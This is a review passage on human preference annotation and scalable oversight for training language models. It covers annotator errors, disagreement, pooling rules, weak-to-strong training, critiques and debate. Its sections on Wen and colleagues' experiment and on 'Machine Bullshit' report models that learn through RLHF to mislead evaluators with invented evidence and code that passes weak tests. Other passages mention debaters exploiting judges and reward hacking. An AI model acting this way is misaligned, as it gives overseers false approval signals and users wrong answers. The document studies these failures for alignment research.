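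### Better instructions and tools

Reducing annotators' mistakes can work better than modelling them. If a pharmacist is 90% accurate and two patients are each 60% accurate, the best possible weighting of their votes is right 90% of the time. If a drug reference raised each patient's accuracy to 80%, a plain majority vote would be right 92.8% of the time. Log-odds weights would then add nothing, because they would also let the two patients outvote the pharmacist when they agree.

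In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how much this kind of support matters. They had the same annotators check preference data under three sets of conditions, then trained a reward model on each resulting dataset.

| What the annotators had | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new data, starting model | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for that pair | 72.1 |
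| Also search engines, language models and a detailed protocol | 74.2 |

Under the full protocol, annotators had to search the web to check factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they still made the final judgment. Each condition used a different subset of the data, and reward models trained on the unchecked subsets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 in the second row may be noise. The gain of 3.2 is much less likely to be noise. Some of it may come from the knowledge of the language models that annotators consulted, but in a separate test, letting language models check the data without people added only 0.1 points.

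Liu, Zeng and colleagues also have better evidence of wrong labels than a count of conflicts. When they reversed the labels on pairs that their checks had rejected and added these pairs to the training data, their 8-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. If the rejected labels had mostly been right, reversing them should have lowered the score. A similar test on the labels that Cleanlab flagged in HH-RLHF would help show whether those labels are wrong.

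Better questions can also prevent some apparent annotator errors. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) built *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test for reward models that handle images and text, with specialists paid $250 an hour. For general questions, three annotators each said whether each answer was correct and which was better. Asking about correctness separately makes it less likely that an annotator's preference for a friendlier style will be mistaken for a factual error. The researchers took the majority verdict on correctness, and left out pairs where all three annotators gave different verdicts on which answer was better or where most called it a tie.

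Expertise mattered even when a program could check the final result. On college-level and mathematics questions, the researchers first selected answers that reached the right result. The specialists then found flawed reasoning in 40% of these answers, which were removed. Reweighting the program's verdicts would not have exposed these flaws, because the program checked only the final result.

None of these experiments compares better instructions with reliability modelling at equal cost. Modelling is also expensive, because several people must judge the same pair. MultiPref's 41,844 judgments cover only 10,461 pairs, and the same budget could have paid for fewer annotators with time to look things up. For existing data, modelling may be the only affordable option, and it works best if the publisher has kept an anonymous identifier for each annotator.

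## Telling mistakes from real disagreement

Methods that estimate annotators' reliability give less weight to an annotator who keeps disagreeing with the others. This makes sense if one answer is better, but if the annotator has different values, these methods treat a minority view as noise.

### Four reasons annotators differ

Two annotators may choose differently because one made a mistake, they read the question differently, they hold different values, or one has no settled opinion. The choices alone rarely show which reason applies.

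| Reason | A hard case | What further data would help |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | A patient prefers the friendly answer that wrongly calls ibuprofen safe with warfarin. He may have missed the error or cared more about tone. | Show him a pharmacist's correction and ask again |
| Different readings | Asked which reply to a grieving man is more "helpful", one annotator picks practical steps and another picks comfort. | Ask for reasons, then define "helpful" and ask again |
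| Different values | A man of 85 wants to stop warfarin because he hates the blood tests. One annotator prefers an answer that respects his choice, another an answer that urges him to continue. | Check that both know the risk of a stroke, then see how they choose in similar cases |
| No settled opinion | An annotator scores the same polite reply to "Hello" 10 out of 100 on one occasion and 100 on another. | Repeat the question after many other items |

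Repeating the question is the easiest of these checks, but a patient with a firm false belief will give the same wrong answer every time, and so will someone who always takes "helpful" to mean comforting. A disagreement probably reflects values only if it remains after the facts are checked and the question is made clearer and asked again.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare annotators' choices with written principles. For example, a medical answer should be accurate, refer people to experts and avoid alarming them. If the principles favour different answers, an annotator's choice shows which principle they put first. If all the principles favour one answer and the annotator picks the other, the choice looks arbitrary. Buyl and colleagues found that such choices were frequent in two safety datasets, though some annotators may have followed a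 principle that was not on the list.

### Asking the same person again

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argued in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (April 2026) that developers should check whether annotators have preferences before deciding how to combine those preferences. They cite sixty years of research showing that people often answer survey questions they have no opinion about.

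One framework places responses on a spectrum by how much they reveal about a person's values. Non-attitudes, given by people with no view on the matter, reveal nothing. Constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time, reveal something. Genuine preferences reveal the most and usually stay stable over time and across wordings. A fourth category, measurement artifacts, covers failures of the procedure, such as a high score from someone who did not read the answer.

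Diagnostics for telling mistakes from real disagreement include repeating an item later, rewording it, reversing the order of the answers, and comparing an annotator's positions on related items. These checks miss people who interpret a criterion differently but consistently.

For repeated items, Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*), in which 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider. They found 44 cases where one person had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because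 it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

These cases cannot show how common each category is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The labels also depend on the researchers' view of which prompts could lead to a preference. Some of the variation may come from the slider, which did not show participants the number they were choosing. Participants also scored up to four models' opening answers together, so one answer's score could depend on the others.

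Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar items. This figure probably includes different answers to the same prompt, which may deserve different scores. In their main count, they found conflicts in 136 of 683 pairs (20%), but a robustness check at the same similarity threshold covered almost 44,000 pairs. Repeated answers would produce far fewer pairs than that, but the check could plausibly reach that number if it paired each prompt's several answers with one another.

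One test of rewording used ratings from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people in the United States rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts that a single researcher judged equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other version of that request. However, the average rating also fell from 80 to 65 between those two prompts, so annotators may have seen a real difference.

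### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues say that filtering out the most inconsistent PluriHarms annotators moves mean harm ratings by over 13 points and flips the majority label between harmful and harmless for 18.6% of prompts. Both figures seem to overstate the effect of filtering.

On average, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher than the less consistent half. If both halves rated equally many prompts, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only 6.6 points.

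The 18.6% comes from simulated panels of five annotators. Panels of consistent annotators reached a different majority verdict from panels drawn from all annotators on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent annotators did so on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, and 28 of 150 is 18.7%, so the published figure appears to add the two counts. Keeping only the consistent annotators would then have changed about 11% of verdicts. The researchers did not test how many verdicts change when they remove a random half of the annotators.

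The researchers also used "inconsistent" in a special sense. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a harm theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected for random prompts rated by the same person. This measure may partly reward strictness, because somebody who rates every prompt about child harm 100 has no variance within that theme and looks perfectly consistent, while somebody who separates mild cases from severe ones looks less consistent.

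Such filtering could silence particular groups. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency was not concentrated in any group they could identify. Among their 97 annotators, ethnicity, sex, age, education, income, politics and religion explained almost none of it. This is somewhat reassuring, but a sample this size could miss small effects.

The reply does not cover people who share an opinion without sharing a background. Less consistent raters tended to give lower average harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and harm rating), so filtering them out would mainly remove people who see less harm. These people may be careless or may hold a more permissive view, and the experiment had no independent standard of harm to show which. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting improves reward models.

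Some of their other suggestions are less likely to silence anyone. Developers could leave greetings out of preference data, let annotators answer "unsure", and repeat 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. For 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. An annotator who picks the same answer in 75% of repeats may have a weak preference that is still worth keeping.

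### What pooling does to real disagreement

Suppose 100 people have firm, well-informed opinions about three new answers, A, B and C. Fifty-five people rank them A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 0.725 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.225 |

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair ranks B first, although 55 people prefer A to B. B's reward is about 0.53 higher than A's, so the model predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, when only 45% do. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that writes A and B equally often, the ideal policy writes B about 200 times as often as A.

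Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the general result for hidden context, their term for anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. The fitted rewards rank answers by average win rate, given unlimited comparisons of evenly sampled pairs and a reward model that can assign any reward to any answer. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count.

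B is a reasonable compromise, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 45 people rank A last. But whether B wins depends on how often C, which nobody ranks first, appears in the data. If developers sample A and B equally often, A comes first when C makes up less than 10% of the sampled answers, and B comes first when C makes up more. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that DPO has the same problem. In one of their examples, raising a third answer's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data.

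The 55 could also make A win by lying. If they claimed to rank the answers A, C, B, the average win rates would be 0.55 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.45 for B. Random dictatorship, which follows the ranking of one person chosen at random, removes this incentive. It is the main example of such a rule in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026).

Comparisons can also hide how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot, most of whose users are well-off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about it and 20% gain 10. Including the information then raises the average benefit by 1.2 points. If the 20% gained only 2 points, including it would lower the average by 0.4. In both cases, if everyone always picks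 the answer they prefer, 80% choose the one without the information.

People's noisy choices can reveal some of this strength of feeling, because someone with a weak preference changes their choice more often. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses this to limit how badly the Borda count can do. Suppose benefits run from 0 to 1 and a person picks the better of two answers with probability σ(s · difference), where s measures how decisively people choose. The best answer's average benefit is then at most

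(s/2 · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)))²

times the Borda winner's. The limit is 1.17 at s = 1 and 6.4 at s = 5. Pooling is therefore fairly safe when preferences have only a mild effect on choices, but the guarantee weakens as people choose more decisively.

### Who disagrees about what

PRISM suggests that people disagree more about values than about basic quality. On average, participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100. They were far more divided on how important it was for a model to reflect their values, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

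People's backgrounds somewhat affected what they discussed. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region, and older people talked more about elections. Many topics still attracted a mixed group. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. People's ratings also differed even on the same prompts.

Model rankings also differed by participants' region. One Mistral model rose seven places when Kirk and colleagues counted only participants in Africa, and one Llama model fell seven places when they counted only those in Asia. But rankings based on random samples of 100 participants also varied a lot, so these shifts are weak evidence of cultural differences.

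Another test used the ratings of 100 Americans to select a model. Choosing only white raters tended to produce a model with a higher average rating across the US sample than choosing a representative group did, but it left non-white participants worse off, which the average didn't show.

No model won a majority either. When the most popular model appeared with three random others, US participants picked it at most 45% of the time. This is well above the 25% expected by chance, and a model picked 45% of the time from a group of four could still beat each of the others in a direct comparison. PRISM also covers only English-speaking crowd workers, who rated short answers from 2023 models. PluriHarms is newer but includes only people in the United States.

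### Methods that keep the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of rewards instead of one. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1, the formula gives 92% when both standard deviations are 0.5 and 64% when both are 2.

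In the HH-RLHF dataset, some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A distributional model, which predicts a range of scores for each answer, did so for 13.4% when answers were compared by scores near the bottom of their ranges. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

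The disagreement in this test came from two sets of instructions, so it reflects different readings of "better" more than different values. Scoring by the bottom of the range also lets a small group that strongly dislikes an answer nearly veto it. That may be desirable for dangerous instructions but not for political opinions.

Voting theory offers other ways to handle the 55 to 45 split. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes a rule that always picks the answer that beats every rival by majority, if there is one. Here that is A. Otherwise, the rule picks at random using carefully chosen probabilities. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims to represent opinions in proportion to their share of the population. Here the model would write A 55% of the time and B 45%, though a single user would still see only one of them.

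Developers can also treat each group's preferences as a separate objective and look for policies on the Pareto front, as *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) does. MaxMin-RLHF instead trains for the least satisfied group. Shirali and colleagues show that developers can't use that objective if they have only comparisons. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards leaves its choices unchanged but can change which group counts as least satisfied. Averaging rewards over groups avoids the problem, because the addition raises every answer's average by the same amount.

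Learning that average requires some information about who made each judgment. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons are not enough, but linking two judgments by the same person allows an approximate correction to DPO. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that DPO, too, needs three-way comparisons when the groups are unknown.

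A small group may not supply enough feedback to train a model. In *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback* (October 2025), Luo, Dahan and Zhu tried to represent a perspective with 50 examples and no further training. They ran the model on each example with and without written feedback from that perspective, and used a sparse autoencoder to translate its internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. They averaged the difference between the two runs across examples to get a steering vector, which they added to the model's internal activity when it answered new questions.

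On international opinion questions, steering reduced the distance between Llama-3.1-8B's predicted answers and people's answers from 0.345 to 0.291, where 0 is a perfect match. Giving the model all the feedback in its prompts and combining the resulting predictions reduced the distance to 0.245. But a language model had written the feedback for these questions. Steering lowered Gemma2-9b's score for detecting hate speech from 36.8 to 21.4. Luo and colleagues also report that steering produced more nonsensical text. They did not test inconsistent feedback.

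None of these methods distinguishes values from false beliefs. If 60% of patients wrongly think ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, a policy that represents opinions proportionally will give users that answer 60% of the time.

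## Feedback from people who cannot check the answer

If most patients believe that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, weighting their votes or representing their views more fairly won't correct the mistake, because people who aren't experts on drug interactions tend to miss the same errors. Developers face this problem whenever a model writes about subjects its annotators don't know, or writes more than they have time to check.

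### Errors that everyone shares

If 101 people each judge a question correctly 60% of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Suppose instead that each person is right 90% of the time on four questions out of five, but only 20% of the time on the fifth, because most people hold the same false belief about it. One person is then right on 76% of all questions. The majority of 101 is right on about 80%, but it is almost always wrong on the hard questions.

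Shared errors also do more damage than random ones during training. If people regularly overlook a certain kind of error or trust a certain tone, answers with those features earn more reward and become more common. A policy can't learn to trigger random mistakes, because no particular wording makes them more likely.

Suppose a model answers a fraction a of questions correctly, and people approve a fraction t of its right answers and f of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is

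a · t + (1 − a) · f

If a model is right half the time, and people approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, they approve 65% of its answers overall. If the model learns to write more convincing wrong answers, and people approve 64% of those, overall approval rises to 77% with no gain in accuracy. To reach 77% through accuracy alone, the model would have to be right 74% of the time.

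The reward for accuracy has also shrunk. Each extra percentage point of accuracy adds t − f points of approval, which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.26 afterwards. Each extra point of approval for wrong answers adds 1 − a points overall, which is 0.5 for this model and 0.8 for one that is right only a fifth of the time. Training therefore rewards persuasion most on questions the model usually gets wrong.

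### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real people. The experiment was early and used small models, but it is still one of the few to measure people's judgments before and after RLHF.

In the first task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. In the second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote. The researchers got the right answers from untimed readers in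 the first task and from an average of 34 tests per program in the second.

They trained two 7-billion-parameter models using PPO. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests in a pilot study.

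| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it answered correctly cannot explain the increase.

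The evaluators tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes for both models' arguments and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540 for the untrained model's). The trained model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

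When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

### Objections to the experiment

The dispute is over whether the reward's flaws were realistic. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of the result to major bugs in the training code. The reward model for the questions never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The policy saw only the start of each passage, which GPT-4o judged insufficient to answer the question in about 87% of cases. The code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems.

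Chandna and colleagues reran the version with chat preferences. They gave the full passage to both models, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the policy could not learn the task, but the older model or the original prompts must also have helped cause accuracy to fall. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two versions.

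Wen and colleagues reply that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time cannot check a long text either, and that many developers shorten inputs to save memory. But their evaluators could search the passage for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it represented. The experiment still shows that a policy trained against a reward model that cannot check its claims can learn to fool people who can check them a little. It is only weak evidence that ordinary RLHF does this when the policy could earn more reward by answering correctly.

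*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a related effect, though it did not measure whether anyone accepted a false answer. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. On a test set about a marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. A model in training can fool other models as well as people. For example, the invented platform rules deceived gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

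### Supervision by non-experts, checked by experts

Researchers testing a remedy need to know which answers are right, but the people supervising the model must not. One solution, called sandwiching, uses a model whose ability lies between that of the non-experts who supervise it and that of the experts who check the result. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) attribute the idea to Cotra in 2021 and early question-answering experiments to Bowman and colleagues in 2022.

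For the warfarin question, patients would supervise a model with more knowledge of pharmacology than they have. They could question it, read its critiques or consult other tools, but they couldn't ask a pharmacist. At the end, pharmacists would grade the trained model's answers. If those answers were nearly as good as the answers of a model supervised by pharmacists, the method might also work where no expert is available.

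The experts must take no part until the final test, because developers who keep changing the method until the pharmacists approve are using the pharmacists' knowledge. Sandwiching also needs tasks that some experts can judge, so it provides only indirect evidence about models that know more than every expert.

### Weak models as teachers

Weak-to-strong training replaces the non-experts with a small model. Researchers train the small model on correct labels, use it to label new examples, and train a larger model on those labels. They compare the larger model with a copy trained on correct labels, often using a metric called performance gap recovered. Elasky and colleagues cite work from 2024 which found that weak supervision can bring out abilities the stronger model already has.

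A student model can outperform its teacher if the teacher's mistakes are random. Suppose the teacher labels 80% of examples correctly. With enough data, a student that cannot memorise the random mistakes may learn the correct pattern and approach 100% accuracy. But if the teacher's mistakes come from labelling every friendly-sounding answer as correct, the student can learn that rule, and its accuracy may stay near 80%.

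In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) applied weak-to-strong training to preferences. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on part of the HH-RLHF comparisons, then had it label the remaining pairs. They trained larger models on those pairs with DPO, using either the small model's labels or the original human ones.

Policies trained on the small model's labels matched or beat those trained on human labels, according to a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged the two kinds of policy about equal on 100 prompts, though a sample that small could miss a difference of ten percentage points. Results were similar for teachers with 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

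When the small model disagreed with the human label, its choice was the better answer in nearly half of cases, though no expert checked the answers. Tao and Li take this result as a sign that human labels are unreliable. The same result would also occur if most of the disputed pairs were almost ties, because either choice would then be right about half the time.

The small model had also learned from human preferences. It could smooth out individual annotators' mistakes, as averaging their judgments would, but it probably kept the errors that most annotators shared. Training used stored answers, so no policy could try new ones and find those that the small model would wrongly approve. The study supports using small models as a cheap source of ordinary preference labels, but it provides little evidence about questions where the annotators are wrong.

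### How a weak model's errors differ from a person's

People and model judges share some biases, such as a tendency to favour long answers. But a patient may misjudge the warfarin question because he is tired or short of time, or because he remembers a friend who took both drugs safely. A small model may misjudge it because it can't follow the argument or because it tends to pick the first answer. It may also have learned about the interaction in training. Adding more weak models to an experiment therefore doesn't necessarily make it a better simulation of a group of people.

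People and models can also respond differently to help. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people and models judged debates on the same topics. People became more accurate overall. Among the models, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. The models started with far higher accuracy than the people, so they had less to learn from the debates. Even so, an experiment with only one of these models as the judge could have been misleading about how debate affects people.

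### Critiques written by a model

A non-expert may miss an error but recognise it once somebody points it out. For example, a model could tell a patient, "Answer A calls ibuprofen safe with warfarin, but the leaflet in the warfarin box warns against it," and the patient could then check the leaflet.

Elasky and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 and 2024 in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though some critiques described problems that did not exist. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were also harder to criticise, so it is unclear whether flaws will become easier or harder to find as models grow.

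Their own experiment used only models, but it measured when a critique helps. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its answer. In one condition, another copy of that model also said whether it agreed with the answer and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The table shows the change in macro-F1, which counts performance on right and wrong answers equally. The percentages in brackets show how often each model solved the problems alone.

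| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Gain from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

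The critic helped when it recognised correct answers better than the judge did and the judge checked its claims. Being better at solving problems was not enough. In the two pairs without a significant gain, the critic recognised correct answers no better than the judge. The judge also checked answers less often when given a critique, and summarised the critic's objection instead of testing it. With only five pairs, these conditions are a plausible hypothesis at best.

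Where the critic helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. In the earlier example, lowering approval of wrong answers from 64% to 54% would raise the reward for each extra point of accuracy from 0.26 to 0.36. Letting the two sides reply to each other had no measurable benefit, so one critique may be enough. However, code and logic puzzles are unusually easy to check once someone has pointed out the error, while a patient may have no comparable way to test a claim about drug interactions.

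### Debate

In debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Proponents hope that pointing out a false claim is easier than defending it, so the debater with the right answer will usually win, even if the judge could not have found that answer alone.

Carro and colleagues tested this with 507 human judgments across five experiments. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. For each subject, they wrote a true and a false statement about each of ten aspects. Participants chose a statement and rated their confidence. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the subject as a whole.

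| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One adviser, arguing for a true or false statement | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the first and last of these gains were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues say the benefit transferred to related questions, but the p-value for that gain was 1.0, so the experiment doesn't establish it.

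Debate's advantage over a single adviser is also less certain than it appears from the table. The percentages are consistent with 92 people in the debate condition, with 38 correct beforehand and 53 afterward, and 80 in the adviser condition, with 41 correct beforehand and 39 afterward. Those who read debates started less accurate and so had more room to improve. Debate leads by about 9 percentage points on final answers alone, with a 95% interval of roughly −6 to 24.

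Even after the debate, a single judge was wrong 42% of the time. Several judges together did better, and Carro and colleagues suggest that a varied group may resist shared biases. When similar judges discussed the answer, a judge who was the only one with the right answer gave it up more often than a judge who was the only one with a wrong answer corrected it. In varied groups, the correction was more common.

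Earlier studies of debate had mixed results. Carro and colleagues report that debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could quote a text the judge couldn't see, but without such hidden information it did not consistently beat a judge who answered directly. Debate may therefore have succeeded partly by giving the judge evidence rather than by exposing bad arguments.

These experiments also don't show what happens when debaters train to win. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Another experiment from the same year found less reward hacking with debate training than with ordinary model feedback.

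*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the models instead cooperate to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that a weak judge can verify. The patient would then only have to check whether the leaflet lists ibuprofen among the medicines to avoid, rather than decide whether it is safe with warfarin.

### Sending hard answers to experts

If a pharmacist has time to review only a tenth of the answers, the developers could send her those that patients feel unsure about. Carro and colleagues found that judges who were highly confident after a debate were more often right, which supports this approach. But training can make confidence a poor guide. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, evaluators accepted more wrong arguments with complete confidence after RLHF than before it. If patients did the same, the pharmacist would not see the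 most convincing errors.

She should therefore also check a random sample of answers, including ones that the patients confidently approved. If half of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the patients approve 90% of the right answers and 64% of the wrong ones, they will approve 450 right answers and 320 wrong ones. About 42% of the approved answers will then be wrong, so even a small sample would reveal the problem.

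Random checks can also remove the incentive to mislead. Suppose an approved answer earns a reward of 1, the pharmacist checks a fraction q of approved answers, and an error she finds earns −K instead. A convincing wrong answer then earns an average of

(1 − q) − q · K

When q is 10% and K is 9, this is zero. The penalties would be rare and large, which would make training noisy. A reward model would still have to learn from them to recognise similar errors in unchecked answers.

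These figures show how random checks could work, but neither Wen and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues tested such checks. The evidence from humans is less direct. For example, specialists found flawed reasoning behind correct results in Multimodal RewardBench.

### When suggestions influence the annotator

A model's help can improve an annotator's judgment or replace it. People often stay close to the first plausible answer they see, a bias called anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers and over 7,000 annotations. The workers read excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston and marked which themes applied, such as vaccine hesitancy or housing. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, either listed below the text or already highlighted.

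The suggestions did not save time. In the New York task, workers without suggestions took 54 seconds per excerpt, while the groups with them averaged 66 to 91 seconds, though those groups also had to rate the suggestions. Workers who saw suggestions generally felt they understood the task better, but they did no better on questions that checked their understanding. They often adopted the suggested labels, which changed the distribution of labels significantly.

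The themes had no answer key, so we can't tell whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse. The experiment does show why developers shouldn't evaluate a model against labels it helped to produce. If an annotator working alone would agree with the model on 60% of items, and adopts its suggestion on half of the others, measured agreement rises to 80% although the model has not improved. Schroeder and colleagues found the same kind of increase when they scored the models against the assisted labels.

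An annotator who reads a critique of a warfarin answer could be influenced in the same way. If developers record the annotator's first judgment before showing any help, as Carro and colleagues did, they can see what changed. They can then use an expert's answers on a sample to check whether the changes were improvements.

### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

If a model already judges as well as the available people, developers may prefer to use it instead of helping them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide, which needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items:

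1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, compare how well that person and the model agree with the remaining annotators.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model agrees at least as well as the person, ρ_f, and the share on which the person agrees at least as well as the model, ρ_h. Ties count towards both.
3. Test statistically whether ρ_f > ρ_h − ε. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the model is.
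4. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets tested. But in its main form the test uses the other annotators' answers as the standard, which is a serious weakness when they are all non-experts. Suppose three patients give the same answers to 100 questions about drugs and are wrong on 20 of them. A model that gives the same answers as the patients has ρ_f = ρ_h = 1, so it meets the condition for any positive allowance. A model that answers every question correctly has ρ_f = 0.8 and ρ_h = 1, so it fails unless the allowance is greater than 0.2.

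Calderon and colleagues also propose a version that uses a single expert as the benchmark. For the warfarin question, developers could compare how often the model and a patient each match the pharmacist. This comparison is more useful here, but the pharmacist still has to label a sample.

The original test also requires the same people to label every item. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by a tenth when three labels are drawn, so a human agreement score of 0.6, for example, must not fall below 0.56 when the model is included. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 cases, or 95 when each used its best prompt.

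Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when the annotators' agreement score is at least 0.2, because lower agreement may mean that they share no clear signal. This threshold doesn't protect against a shared false belief, which raises agreement. In their simulations, the test made more correct decisions than earlier tests, but the simulated annotators observed each item's true label with random noise, so they had no false belief in common.

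## Feedback from users in ordinary conversation

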